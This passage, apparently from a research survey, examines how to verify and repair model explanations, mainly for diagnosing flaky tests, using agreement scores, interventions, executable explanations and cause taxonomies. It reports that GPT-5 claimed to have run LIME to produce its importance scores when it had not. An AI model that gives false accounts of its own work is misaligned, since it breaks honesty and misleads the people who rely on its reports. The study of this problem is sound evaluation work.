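Instead of merging explanations, an evaluator can measure how far they agree and distrust the cases where they don't. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, defines a score for this. It uses conventional models of tabular data, and SHAP, a method that divides credit for a prediction among the input features. For a case x on which k models make the same prediction,

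R(x) = average rank correlation between the models' feature scores, over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs

To test it, the study calculated R from four models and checked whether a fifth gave a similar explanation. The fifth model agreed 89.2% of the time when R was above 0.7 and 34.1% of the time when R was below 0.5.

Such a score is needed because, in the same data, 35.4% of the pairs of models that made the same prediction had substantially different feature rankings. For defendants whom two models both rated as likely to reoffend, the most important feature was prior convictions in one model and age in the other. Training one type of model repeatedly wouldn't have revealed this. Two copies of XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, agreed perfectly when trained on the same data with different random seeds, while XGBoost and logistic regression trained on the same data had an average correlation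 of only 0.37.

R predicts whether another model would give the same explanation, so it measures stability rather than truth. Five models can agree because they all rely on the same misleading feature. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic and warns that its thresholds may not suit other settings. R also concerns feature scores, so 0.7 may not mean the same thing for agreement between written causes.

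Stable explanations may still be more likely to be correct. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) simulated data with known relationships and found that when equally accurate models agreed on their feature scores, the scores were more likely to match those relationships. Agreement on predictions was less informative. They still conclude that such explanations can suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Evaluators can first check the cases where models disagree, but cases where they all agree may still need checking.

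### Whose reasoning does a merged explanation describe?

The main objection to merging is that the result may describe no model's reasoning. Even a coherent merged text can be one that none of the models would have written. Worse, it can contradict the label that the same models chose. Here three invented models consider whether `test_append_circuit` is flaky:

| Model | Do the circuits differ between runs? | Does the check fail on some circuits? | Label |
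|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Flaky |
| B | Yes | No | Not flaky |
| C | No | Yes | Not flaky |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Not flaky |

Each model is consistent, because a test is flaky (fails at random) only if both answers are yes. A majority accepts each claim, and the two claims together imply that the test is flaky, but a majority also votes that it isn't. Merging only the explanations of models that chose the winning label avoids this contradiction, but here it leaves no claims to report, since B and C share none. The evaluator would do better to report the disagreement.

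The objection matters little to a developer, who needs the right cause rather than a model's own reason. Li sees the purpose of merging similarly: each explanation in the set describes one fitted model, while the merged one describes patterns in the data without identifying causes. For a developer, the merged explanation is therefore still only a proposed cause to check against the code.

The objection is decisive when someone is entitled to the reason for a particular decision. Li notes that US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give a specific reason. If one model refused the loan, merging explanations from five other models gives the applicant the reasons that models tend to generate for such applications. The merged explanation might match the real reason by chance, but merging tends to remove whatever is specific to the model that made the decision.

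In a third case, the ensemble itself makes the decision. The vote is then the reason for its label, so an honest explanation gives the vote count and the cause stated by each model or run, including those in the minority. Merging the explanations into one paragraph hides this information. An auditor can still run a counterfactual test on the ensemble as if it were one model, by editing the report and repeating the whole vote.

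## Verifying an explanation after it is written, and repairing it

A cause proposed by merging several models' answers still needs to be checked. Post-hoc verification compares a finished explanation with evidence that the model did not write. Evidence from the world, such as the test's code or the result of rerunning it, shows whether a claim is true. To check whether the claim was the model's reason, evaluators use evidence from the model, such as the labels it gives to edited reports. They should record the two results separately.

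### Checking claim by claim

1. Split the explanation into claims that can each be true or false separately.
2. Check each claim against evidence that the model did not write, such as code, logs or measurements. A second answer from the same model doesn't count.
3. Test the causal claim by intervention: change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same, and see whether the effect changes.
4. Accept the explanation if it makes a causal claim and all its claims hold. If a claim fails and the evidence supplies a correction, rewrite the explanation and start again from step 1. Otherwise, withhold it and tell the user that the cause is unconfirmed.

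The seed explanation for issue #5217 contains five claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The test calls `random_circuit` | The test's code |
| The calls set no seed | The same lines of code |
| Each run builds different circuits | The circuits printed from two runs |
| The check fails on some of them | A log of circuits and results over many runs |
| The missing seed makes the test flaky | Reruns with the seed fixed |

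The fifth claim could be false even if the first four are true, because the circuits might differ on every run while something else, such as a slow machine, caused the failures. Only the intervention can rule that out.

The obvious intervention is to add a seed, as Qiskit's developers did, and rerun the test, but a series of passes is weak evidence if failures are rare. If one run in 100 fails, the unrepaired test would still pass 36 times in a row about 70% of the time, and it would take about 300 runs to bring the chance of an unbroken series of passes down to 5%. A developer who adds a useless delay can therefore easily see a few dozen passes and believe the timing explanation.

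Starting from a failure is quicker. The evaluator records the seeds that `random_circuit` picks, waits for a run to fail, and reruns the test 20 times with that run's seeds, then 20 times with the seeds from a run that passed. If the test always fails with the failing seeds and always passes with the passing ones, the seeds determine the result. Adding the delay while keeping the failing seeds also tests the timing explanation, because if the test still fails every time, the delay doesn't fix the failure. The experiment doesn't show why the check fails on those particular circuits, but the seed explanation doesn't cover that.

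The timing explanation may fail before the intervention. It assumes that the append operation is still running when the test runs its check. An ordinary function call finishes before the next line runs, so the claim is false if the code starts no background task. The symptom explanation would pass every lookup because all its claims are true, but it fails step 4 because it makes no causal claim.

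### A rewrite can correct the cause and hide the reason

None of the five checks involves the model that labelled the report. To learn whether the missing seed led to the label, the evaluator has to edit the report and have the model label it again, as in the counterfactual tests described earlier.

Suppose that the report includes a log with a timeout, and that the model chose "flaky" because of it and gave the timing explanation. A verifier reruns the test, rejects that explanation, and replaces it with the seed explanation:

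| Explanation | True of the test? | The model's reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing, as the model wrote it | No | Yes |
| Seed, after the rewrite | Yes | No |

The developer can now repair the test. But an auditor has lost the only sign that the model reacts to timeouts, so they won't expect it to label a reliable test "flaky" just because a log mentions a timeout. The rewrite does the most harm under a heading such as "Why the model chose this label".

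The simplest safeguard is to keep both explanations. The seed explanation goes under "Cause of the failures", with the reruns as evidence. The model's original explanation stays in the record of the decision, beside the results of editing the report. The evaluator could also give the model the verified cause and ask for its label again. The new label might depend on that cause, but the timeout is still in the report, so the evaluator would have to repeat the edits to check.

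### Ordered checks for cloud failures

Large online services need this kind of verification because a fault in one component often causes errors in another. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) tested how six open models diagnosed faults in two such systems. The models received automatic alerts and information about how the components were connected. For each fault, they proposed three possible causes, each with a component, a fault type, the path along which the fault had spread, and a justification. The study ran 48,000 simulated scenarios, replaying 300 faults with different models, instructions and input formats, which took 228 days of computing time.

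GPT-5 then searched 3,073 of the resulting records for 16 kinds of reasoning failure. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 30, with a kappa of 0.92. GPT-5 began with eight checks on each proposed cause, in this order:

1. Do the alerts it cites exist? If not, skip the other seven checks.
2. Does it read the measurements correctly? A fall in memory use, for example, is not a sign of a memory leak.
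3. Does it blame a component that only reported the problem?
4. Did the supposed cause happen before its effect?
5. Do the alerts or the system's connections support the causal link?
6. If it blames one copy of a service, does any evidence single out that copy?
7. Did the model have a sensible reason for choosing this evidence, such as taking the earliest alerts?
8. Is the evidence strong enough for the claim?

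GPT-5 next checked the whole record for four procedural failures: keeping a claim after new evidence contradicted it, treating imagined tool results as real, speculating instead of checking, and repeating the same plans. Finally, it looked for settling on one cause too early, invalid inferences, contradictions and arithmetic errors.

Checking an explanation's basic facts before its causal claim saves work, because a simple lookup can rule out an explanation that relies on an alert nobody received. For a flaky test, this means confirming that the function named in the explanation exists before asking whether it caused the failure.

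Qwen 3 32B, the best model overall, included the right component and type of fault among its three proposals in at most 36% of cases on one system and 9% on the other. Random guessing would have achieved 6% and 0.4%. All six models are well behind today's best, so these scores are less lasting than the findings about which failures accompanied wrong answers. The strongest signs of a wrong answer were premature commitment, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to drop a contradicted claim. When GPT-5 found one of these, a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points less likely. Three of the four are visible only in the record of the model's reasoning, so a verifier who sees just the finished explanation will miss them.

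Surprisingly, blaming the reporting component and relying on weak evidence were more common in records with a correct answer. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to the requirement to give three proposals. A weak third proposal could get a record flagged for one of these errors even when the first proposal was right, so verifiers should record results for each proposal rather than for each case.

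Lookups can't confirm a cause, because the connections they check show only how a fault could have spread. When Llama 3.3 could use tools to explore the second system, at least one of its three paths followed real connections in 73% of cases, but it found the right component and type of fault in under 2%. Confirming the cause in a live system would take an intervention, such as undoing a recent change to the suspected component and seeing whether the alerts stop.

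Riddell and colleagues recommend filtering proposed causes by timing, connections and strength of evidence before ranking them. They didn't test whether such filters improve accuracy.

### Explanations that a machine can run

Some explanations describe a procedure that a verifier can run. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) calls these executable explanations. The model writes its reasoning as a series of instructions, without intermediate results or the final answer. A "blind" executor then receives the instructions but not the question. It uses GPT-4o mini to interpret each step and conventional software to do the arithmetic and matching. The explanation passes if the executor reaches the correct answer.

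The main measure is execution consistency:

consistency = questions that both the model and the executor get right / questions that the model gets right

Yang had GPT-4o mini answer 200 questions from each of six collections, using four styles of prompt. The averages were:

| Questions | Model correct | Executor correct | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.2% | 92.1% | 98.1% |
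| MATH (harder mathematics) | 75.6% | 72.5% | 95.4% |
| CRUXEval (what a program does) | 44.9% | 43.5% | 94.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 70.0% | 61.9% | 85.8% |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 67.6% | 49.3% | 68.2% |
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 24.0% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Executing the steps works well when they contain everything the answer needs, as in arithmetic, and badly when the answer depends on facts from elsewhere. The style of prompt also affects consistency. On BBH, ordinary chain-of-thought and a prompt that asks for a plan first gave nearly the same accuracy (71.5% and 70.0%), but consistency was 95.8% with ordinary chain-of-thought and 45.7% with the plan-first prompt.

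A label is harder to verify this way than a number, because an executor choosing between only "flaky" and "not flaky" will be right about half the time even if the steps give it no useful information. Evaluators should therefore also run the executor on an empty explanation and compare the two results.

The executor has to reach the correct answer, not the model's, so an accurate record of how a model went wrong would fail. Passing shows that the steps are enough to solve the problem, but not that the model followed them. For #5217, the executable explanation could be a script that runs the test with the failing seeds and then with the passing ones. The script would show a developer the cause, but not how the model chose its label.

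### An exact answer key

If a system is small enough, software can work out every relevant fact about it exactly. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used this to test language models that explain the actions of a program following a policy, which is a rule that selects an action in each situation. A developer who asks a language model why the policy moved right, for example, might get a fluent answer but have no way to check it.

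Model checking goes through every state that the system can reach. For each state *s*, it calculates V(*s*), the highest possible probability of eventually reaching the goal. The value of an action *a* is then

Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) V(*s*′), summed over the possible next states *s*′

Suppose moving right on ice leads to the intended square 80% of the time and to each of two other squares 10% of the time. If the chances of success from those three squares are 0.9, 0.5 and 0, respectively, moving right has a chance of success of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.77. If the chance for moving down is 0.60, an explanation that calls "down" the best move is false.

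Gross and Spieker asked three models questions of this kind in seven small problems, including a frozen lake, the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and workshop job scheduling. The questions included naming the best or worst action and recognizing states from which success was impossible. On cases chosen to be difficult, Qwen3.5 averaged 85%, Gemma 4 31B 70% and Gemma 3 1B 43%, while random answers averaged 51%. Even Qwen3.5 scored only 59% on job scheduling, where random answers scored 53%.

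The averages are rough. In four of the seven problems, every score for judging which of two states was safer or more promising was exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers. This suggests that each score was based on a single pair of states.

The test checks the facts an explanation would rest on, not the explanation itself. Gross and Spieker regard passing as necessary, since a model that can't tell which action is best can't reliably explain why the policy took it, but not as sufficient. They say the test measures faithfulness to the environment, which this report calls correctness. The policy may have picked the best action for a bad reason, which the answer key wouldn't show. Gross and Spieker point out that passing also doesn't show that the language model's wording reflects its own computation.

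### Trying out the changes that an explanation predicts

A verifier needs the model's answers to other inputs to check an explanation against the model. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), Teofili, Firmani and colleagues used such answers to compare self-explanations with post-hoc methods, which involve editing the input many times and recording how the label changes. The task was to decide whether two records, such as product listings from different shops, describe the same thing.

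GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B labelled pairs of records from ten datasets. They also scored the importance of each field or word, and proposed an edit that should reverse the label. Teofili and colleagues then tested both parts of the explanation:

- **Scores:** they removed the highest-scoring 10% of the fields or words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured the area under the curve of the model's F1. A low area is good, because removing what really mattered should ruin the labels quickly.
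- **Edits:** they made the proposed change and counted how often the label reversed.

For the field scores, self-explanations had areas of 0.15 to 0.32, while the post-hoc methods had areas below 0.1. When Teofili and colleagues had GPT-5 edit whole fields, its edits reversed the label 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the prompt. Edits from the post-hoc methods reversed it 82% to 100% of the time.

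The prompt also affected which fields the models called important. The average rank correlation between the scores from two prompts was above 0.6 for GPT-5 but below 0.4 for Claude. Claude's scores were also much less faithful when its label was wrong than when it was right, with a gap of nearly 0.5 on the area measure under two of the three prompts. A prompt with worked examples reduced this gap to 0.09. For GPT-5 and Llama, faithfulness differed little between right and wrong labels.

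The comparison favors the post-hoc methods. One of them, CERTA, looks for edits that have already reversed the label, so its 100% success rate is close to guaranteed. The gap therefore measures the difference between predicting that an edit would change the label and having tried it. A verifier can close much of this gap with one query per explanation. It makes the edit that the self-explanation proposes, asks for the label again, and discards the explanation if the label stays the same.

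Teofili and colleagues also asked each model 20 times how it had produced its scores. Claude's answers described a simple comparison of fields and stated that it had not run a formal method. GPT-5's answers usually described running LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's answers on many altered inputs, and quoted the equations, but several then called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". The method described in Llama's answers changed from one record to the next. None of the models had run an algorithm such as LIME, so a model's account of how it made an explanation needs verifying as much as the explanation does.

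### Using the explanation to narrow the search

Post-hoc methods are expensive because every edit requires another query. Five words can be masked in only 31 combinations, but the camera listings in this study averaged 229 words and word pieces. Teofili and colleagues therefore built Ellmer, which uses self-explanations to decide where to look:

1. Ask the model for importance scores under three different prompts.
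2. Take the top *k* fields or words from each answer, and keep the *k* that appear most often. For words, *k* starts at 5; for fields, it starts at half of them.
3. If the scores of those kept don't add up to more than 0.5, increase *k*.
4. Run a post-hoc method that edits only what remains.

Ellmer scored nearly as well as the full methods, which did slightly better overall. With CERTA, the area differed by 0.01 on average, and the edits reversed the label every time. The paper's abstract reports a saving of up to tenfold, while its results section reports a 10- to 100-fold saving in tokens processed.

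The design treats the self-explanation as a guess about where to search. This is sensible because the text is easy to generate but unreliable. However, the search can miss a reason that the model never mentions. Suppose that a model labels #5217 "flaky" because of the title but lists only words from the code under all three prompts. Ellmer would never edit the title, and would report the most influential of the listed code words instead. The threshold in step 3 doesn't help, because it applies to a sum of scores that the model itself assigned. An evaluator who suspects a hidden cue should add it to the search by hand, along with a few words picked at random.

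### Repair by self-critique

A model can also try to repair its explanation before anyone else checks it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tested this on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 cases from each of three datasets. Each model labelled a case and explained the label, then went through up to three rounds of receiving feedback and rewriting the explanation without changing the label.

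The feedback took several forms. In one version, the model wrote a critique of its own explanation. In the others, it received the five input words that had mattered most to the label, according to its own ranking, its attention weights or a gradient method. The researchers scored the results with the insertion test described earlier, which counts an explanation as unfaithful if it omits an inserted word that changed the label:

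| Explanation | Share omitting the word |
|---|---|
| First draft | 54.8% |
| The most typical of 20 drafts | 49.7% |
| Rewritten after the model's critique | 47.6% |
| Rewritten with words the model ranked | 37.2% |
| Rewritten with words from the gradient method | 36.3% |
| Rewritten with words from attention weights | 36.0% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. Lists of words helped far more than critiques, although the critiques made the explanations longer.

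The gain is probably smaller than it looks. The feedback lists words for the model to mention, and the test measures whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Many of the inputs are only a sentence or two long, so a list of five words covers much of the text and will often include the inserted one. The explanations also got longer with each round, and the test has no penalty for needless mentions. Giving the model five random words instead would show how much of the gain comes from naming more of the input. Scoring the rewrites by phi or F-AUROC would also help.

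The model's own ranking did almost as well as the measured ones. The researchers conclude that models can identify the words that influence their outputs, which fits Brandl and Eberle's finding that highlighted words affect the label. But the similar results are weak evidence for that conclusion if any five words would have produced much of the gain.

Self-critique adds no outside evidence, so it can't reliably correct an explanation that gives the wrong cause. For #5217, attention weights might highlight "flaky" in the title. The rewritten explanation would then mention that word, which would make it more faithful but wouldn't help anyone fix the test.

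### Repair by training

Self-critique has to be repeated for every explanation, while training changes the explanations that a model writes in the first place. The difficulty is that nobody has a set of faithful explanations to train on. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka built approximate ones by measuring what affected the model's labels:

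1. Record the model's label ŷ for an input x.
2. Black out each word *w* in turn and measure how far the probability of that label falls: influence of *w* = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without *w*).
3. Turn the most influential word into a one-word explanation. The model learns to name the word, to copy the text with the word blacked out, or to replace the word so that the label changes.
4. Train the model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 of its original training examples so that it doesn't lose other skills.

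Doi and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, separately for each task and style. They then carried out the edit that each new explanation implied and counted how often the label changed. The larger model's results, before and after training, were:

| Style of explanation | Sentiment of tweets | Relation between two sentences | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
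| Black it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine scores rose. Training on the correct labels alone improved the scores little or not at all, so the gains came from the explanations rather than from practice at the task.

The scores for naming a word look low mainly because of the one-word limit, since often no single word decides the label. On 1,000 of the tweets used for training, blacking out the most influential word changed the larger model's label only 30.4% of the time. With two possible labels, no other single word could have done better, so the score of 25.5% is close to the maximum. The comparison is approximate because the test used different tweets and training also changes the model.

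Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the model wasn't trained on. A model that had learned to name influential words in tweets improved by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. The words it named on news topics, such as "Iraq" and "Google", suited the new task, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorized emotional words. The styles that black out or replace a word didn't transfer reliably to new tasks. Transfer between styles was better, and learning to name the decisive word also helped the model black it out or replace it without training in either.

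When Doi and colleagues let the larger model name any number of words, its score on tweets rose from 23.4% before training to 43.5% after. They didn't test free-text explanations. The training and the test also both rely on blacking out words, so the model may have learned to pass this particular test.

This training teaches a model to report what changes its label, whether or not it is a good reason for the label. If the title of #5217 decided the label, a well-trained model would name a word from the title. To teach a model to cite a missing seed, the training set would also need examples in which someone added the missing information and recorded whether the label changed.

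## Tying explanations to a fixed list of root causes

Training can teach a model to name the words that changed its label, but the model can still describe a cause in any terms. A root-cause taxonomy partly limits this by providing a fixed list of causes, each with a definition. The model chooses from the list and explains its choice in its own words.

Definitions give a term such as "timing" the same meaning in every answer. The forced choice rules out the symptom explanation for issue #5217, because "results vary between runs" isn't a cause on the list. When people and models choose from the same list, an evaluator can also count votes, calculate kappa and check an answer against the known cause without deciding whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

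Some categories tell a developer much more than others. Sivaloganathan and colleagues sorted the 71 flaky tests in their collection by cause and by fix. Two of the tests had two causes each, so the table adds up to 73:

| Cause | Tests | Recurring fix | Tests with that fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness | 14 | Set a fixed seed | 12 |
| Multi-threading | 10 | Use a single thread | 4 |
| Software environment | 8 | Change the environment | 5 |
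| Floating-point operations | 7 | Adjust the tolerance | 5 |
| Network | 6 | Synchronize | 1 |
| Unhandled exception | 4 | Add an exception handler | 4 |
| Visualization | 4 | None | – |
| Unordered collection | 1 | Use keys for order | 1 |
| Others | 12 | None | – |
| Unknown | 7 | None | – |

The label "Randomness" almost identifies the repair, although the developer still has to find the call that needs a seed. "Multi-threading" is less helpful, because six of the ten tests with that label needed some other repair. "Others" only rules out eight causes.

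### Writing the list and using it

1. Define each cause in a sentence or two. Add one case that belongs and one that looks similar but doesn't.
2. Write boundary rules for causes that overlap, such as a timeout that happens only on one type of processor.
3. Let the model choose several causes, "other" or "unknown". "Other" means that the cause is clear but missing from the list, while "unknown" means that the evidence doesn't settle it.
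4. Require evidence for every cause chosen, such as a line of code or a log entry, and a sentence on how it produces the failure.
5. Have two people label the same sample separately, and measure their agreement for each cause. Only then compare the model with them. If the two people disagree often, revise the definitions and test them on new cases.

For issue #5217, a good answer would give "randomness" as the cause, the two calls to `random_circuit` as the evidence, and the seed explanation as the linking sentence. Without the fourth step, a model could choose "randomness" and justify it by saying the test behaves randomly.

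The fifth step starts with people because a model can't be expected to match labels that experts disagree on. Measuring agreement separately for each cause also matters, since high agreement on a common cause can hide poor agreement on a rare one.

Many taxonomies have levels, with "memory leak" listed under "performance problem", for example. Levels let a model give the broader cause when the evidence doesn't support the narrower one. They also let an evaluator distinguish a near miss from an answer in the wrong branch.

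### How often models choose the right cause

Sivaloganathan and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, a list of nine causes, consisting of the eight named in the table above and "others". The models first judged whether a report concerned a flaky test, then answered a follow-up question about its root cause.

The study's abstract credits Gemini 2.5 Flash with a score of 0.9643 for root-cause identification. The results table lists that figure as recall for *detection*. It corresponds to recognizing 54 of 56 flaky reports as flaky. There were no reliable tests among the 56, so a model that always answered "flaky" would have scored a perfect 1. In the same row, Gemini's F1 for the root cause is only 0.467. The best root-cause F1 in the table is 0.6457, from GPT-4.1 mini. (These F1 scores are averages over the causes, weighted by how often each cause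 occurs.)

Even 0.6457 is probably too high. It is the highest of 84 scores, one for each combination of seven models and 12 kinds of input, and the lowest is 0.34. Each score is based on only 38 to 64 reports, so the highest is partly due to chance.

The best-performing input also contained information that someone diagnosing a new report wouldn't have. It included all the comments on the report, in which developers may discuss the cause. When the models had complete code files, adding the comments raised root-cause F1 for all seven models by 0.05 to 0.15, though the comparison isn't exact because one setting covered 64 reports and the other 56. The code also came from the pull request that fixed the test, which shows roughly where to look.

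The test was also unfair to the models because the researchers had labelled seven causes "unknown" but left that option off the models' list. A model could match those labels only by answering "unknown", which the rules didn't allow.

Careful definitions alone don't solve the problem. *AutoEmpirical* (Yu, Hu et al., 2025) tested five models on 684 problems in JavaScript deep-learning software that experts had already labelled. The models received a complete taxonomy with a description of every category. It had five broad root causes divided into 17 narrower ones, such as an operation the software doesn't yet support. The best model, from the Gemini family, chose the right narrow cause only 49% of the time.

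That is far better than guessing among 17 causes, but a developer who relied on it would be wrong about half the time. The scoring also counts a neighboring cause as just as wrong as one from a different branch.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the models did badly because the reports lacked detailed code, but they didn't test this by adding the code. Missing code is unlikely to be the only reason, because most models in the quantum study had code and still scored around 0.4 to 0.5. Newer models would probably do better in both studies, but a model that must always name a cause will still guess when it lacks evidence, and its answer won't show that it guessed.

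### Rules for causes that overlap

A boundary rule determines which label to use when two causes fit. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) tried this in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, where they had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 sort 559 reports of repaired flaky tests from SAP HANA into 16 causes.

The task was easier than diagnosis because every report had a field where the developers stated the root cause. The models only had to match that statement to a category. For example, one field read "Ordered results expected, but unordered results produced," which belongs in the category of tests that make brittle assumptions about their results.

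Each model labelled each report five times, and its answer counted only if it gave the same label at least four times. The final label was the majority choice among the models. People decided the label for the 55 reports where only two models gave a stable answer and those two disagreed.

The first round of labels revealed overlaps, so the researchers added a code book with three rules:

- Choose "platform" if the error occurs only in a certain setup.
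- Choose "asynchronous wait" over "timeout" if the time runs out during a method call within the test.
- Choose "concurrency" over "memory management" if the memory error comes from something like a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two threads acts first.

Across the 50 reports in the human sample, agreement between the models' final labels and the human labels rose from a kappa of 0.50 to 0.63. If the sample's mix of causes resembled that of the full set, the gain amounts to about six more matching labels. The rules probably helped, but the sample is too small to show how much. An evaluator who copies this approach should test the finished rules on reports that nobody consulted while writing them.

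The three models agreed with one another more closely (0.78) than with people. The two figures come from different versions of kappa, but the gap is still a reason not to treat agreement between models as proof that a taxonomy works. Models can agree on a reading of a definition that the people who wrote it didn't intend.

Most of the remaining disagreements involved reports that fit several categories. Berndt and colleagues therefore suggest, probably rightly, that future work assign several causes to a flaky test. A boundary rule makes labels consistent by discarding a factor that may have been necessary for the failure. If a test times out only on one type of processor, the first rule labels it "platform". A manager who counts the timeouts will miss it, even though a longer time limit might have fixed the test.

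### When the order of the checks decides the result

Discarding one of two causes can also distort the totals. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured this effect on wrong answers to math problems in 11 languages. A judge model read each solution, and a program turned the judge's findings into one label. The labels describe how a solution fails, not why a test is flaky, but an evaluator might use the same method to sort explanations by cause.

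The two most important categories here are "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a required part of the problem but later drops or misuses it, and "reasoning drift", in which the first steps are right but a later error spreads through the rest of the solution. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, looked for evidence of each category separately. A program then went through the categories in a fixed order and assigned the first one for which the judge had found any evidence.

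Twelve models produced 1,546 wrong answers, and 775 of them (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category. In nearly all of these, the two categories were collapse and drift, so the program assigned whichever it checked first. Beesetty tried all six orders that could make a difference, and the share of failures labelled "collapse" ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Checking drift before collapse changed which category of failure was most common in 11 of the 12 models.

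The judge's findings were identical in all six versions, but a reader who saw only one version could have concluded either that models mostly drop parts of a problem or that they mostly drift. The simplest safeguard is to report every category that has evidence, along with how often categories occur together. If each case must have a single label, the evaluator should try the other orders and publish the range of results.

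### Agreeing on the answer but not the category

Beesetty also had native speakers review 179 of the solutions. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge about whether the final answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932. On the 142 solutions that the reviewers considered wrong, they also said whether the failure was a collapse, and there kappa was only 0.093. The counts show how a kappa that low can arise:

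| | Judge: collapse | Judge: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: collapse | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| Reviewer: no collapse | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Total | 94 | 48 | 142 |

1. The judge and the reviewers agree on 38 + 34 = 72 solutions, so the observed agreement is 72/142, or 0.507.
2. The judge chose "collapse" for 94/142 of the solutions (0.662), and the reviewers for 52/142 (0.366). If the two had nothing to do with each other, both would choose it 0.662 × 0.366 = 0.242 of the time.
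3. Both would reject it 0.338 × 0.634 = 0.214 of the time. The agreement expected by chance is the sum, about 0.457.
4. Kappa is (0.507 − 0.457)/(1 − 0.457), or about 0.09.

Half the labels match, but kappa indicates that two raters choosing labels at random, with the same label frequencies, would have agreed nearly as often.

A kappa near zero might mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply. To test this, a second group of native speakers labelled the same 142 solutions. The two groups had a kappa of 0.659 on the 121 solutions for which both gave a definite answer, so people could apply the category fairly consistently. A second judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 more (0.333) than with either group of people (0.064 and 0.090), so comparing only the two models would have given a different impression.

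Beesetty then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions the reviewers had used. On 106 solutions, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, close to the agreement between the two groups of people. The judge model was the same, so most of the problem came from its original instructions.

The human instructions defined collapse more narrowly than the judge's original instructions, included an example, and asked one yes-or-no question. The original instructions told the judge to search every solution for every kind of failure, which may have encouraged it to find failures. They also told it to grade against the reference answer. The experiment doesn't show which difference mattered most, but an evaluator can avoid all of them by giving people and models the same instructions.

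The figure of 0.636 excludes solutions that the second reviewers or the judge called unclear, so agreement across all cases would probably be lower. The study is also narrow, with one main category and eight types of school math problem. Its exact percentages won't apply to software faults, but any program that checks overlapping categories in order can produce the same distortion.

Some of the disagreement came from errors in the problems. In the English text of one problem, each of a man's dogs had 13 puppies "with spots". The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots, which changed the correct answer from 89% to 11%, but the answer key still listed 89%. In the 32 Bengali and Chinese solutions to the two versions of this problem, the judge found 27 collapses, while the two groups of reviewers found four and eight.

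The judge had attributed a translator's omission to the models. If one category is unusually common in a group of cases, an evaluator should read some of those cases before reporting the rate, because the known answer or cause may be wrong.

### Telling the model the category

Lu and colleagues' study of vulnerabilities provides some evidence of how much a model's explanations improve when it already has the right category and so avoids the error-prone step of choosing one. The study uses the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of software weaknesses in which CWE-476, for example, means that a program uses a pointer that doesn't point to anything.

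The plainer prompt gave the ten models the code and asked whether it was vulnerable. The other prompt also named a type of weakness and asked whether the code contained it. The models gave a mismatched cause in 34.6% of their correct verdicts under the plainer prompt (406 of 1,172) and in 26.1% when the prompt named the type (319 of 1,222).

The prompt supplied part of the answer, so the comparison doesn't show that models do better when they choose from a list. When a program scans new code, the weakness to look for is unknown. The program could prompt the model about each likely type in turn, but every extra prompt is another chance for a false alarm.

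Naming the type helped with some weaknesses much more than others. For CWE-476, the share of all answers with a mismatched cause fell from 72.5% to 52.0%. For CWE-787, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, the share fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. In the test on rewritten programs, naming the type cut the average fall in F1 from 26.7 to 14.5 points, so the models relied less on surface features when given the type.

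Over a quarter of the correct verdicts still had a wrong cause, even though the prompt had named the right type. A model told to look for a write outside the allotted memory can still identify the wrong line or incorrectly explain how the program reaches it.

### Training on structured explanations

Another approach is to train a model to build its explanation from parts that a reader can check. Lu and colleagues did this with DAGVUL, which fixes the form of the explanation. The "DAG" in the name stands for directed acyclic graph, a network of steps in which no chain of reasoning can loop back on itself. Each explanation contains:

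- facts taken directly from the code, such as the size of a buffer
- inferences, each of which cites the earlier steps it depends on by number
- a conclusion that either describes a confirmed flaw or argues that the code is safe

The model was first trained to imitate 8,157 explanations that DeepSeek-R1 had written with access to the documented causes. It then wrote new explanations and received rewards when every path from a fact led to a conclusion, and when DeepSeek-R1 judged that the conclusion matched the documented cause.

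The test set had 114 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable. These are the results for Qwen3-8B under the plainer prompt, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Version of the model | Flaws found with the right cause (of 57) | False alarms on safe code | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to reason step by step | 44 | 33 | 65.7% |
| Trained to imitate ordinary reasoning | 49 | 46 | 64.5% |
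| DAGVUL | 33 | 3 | 71.0% |

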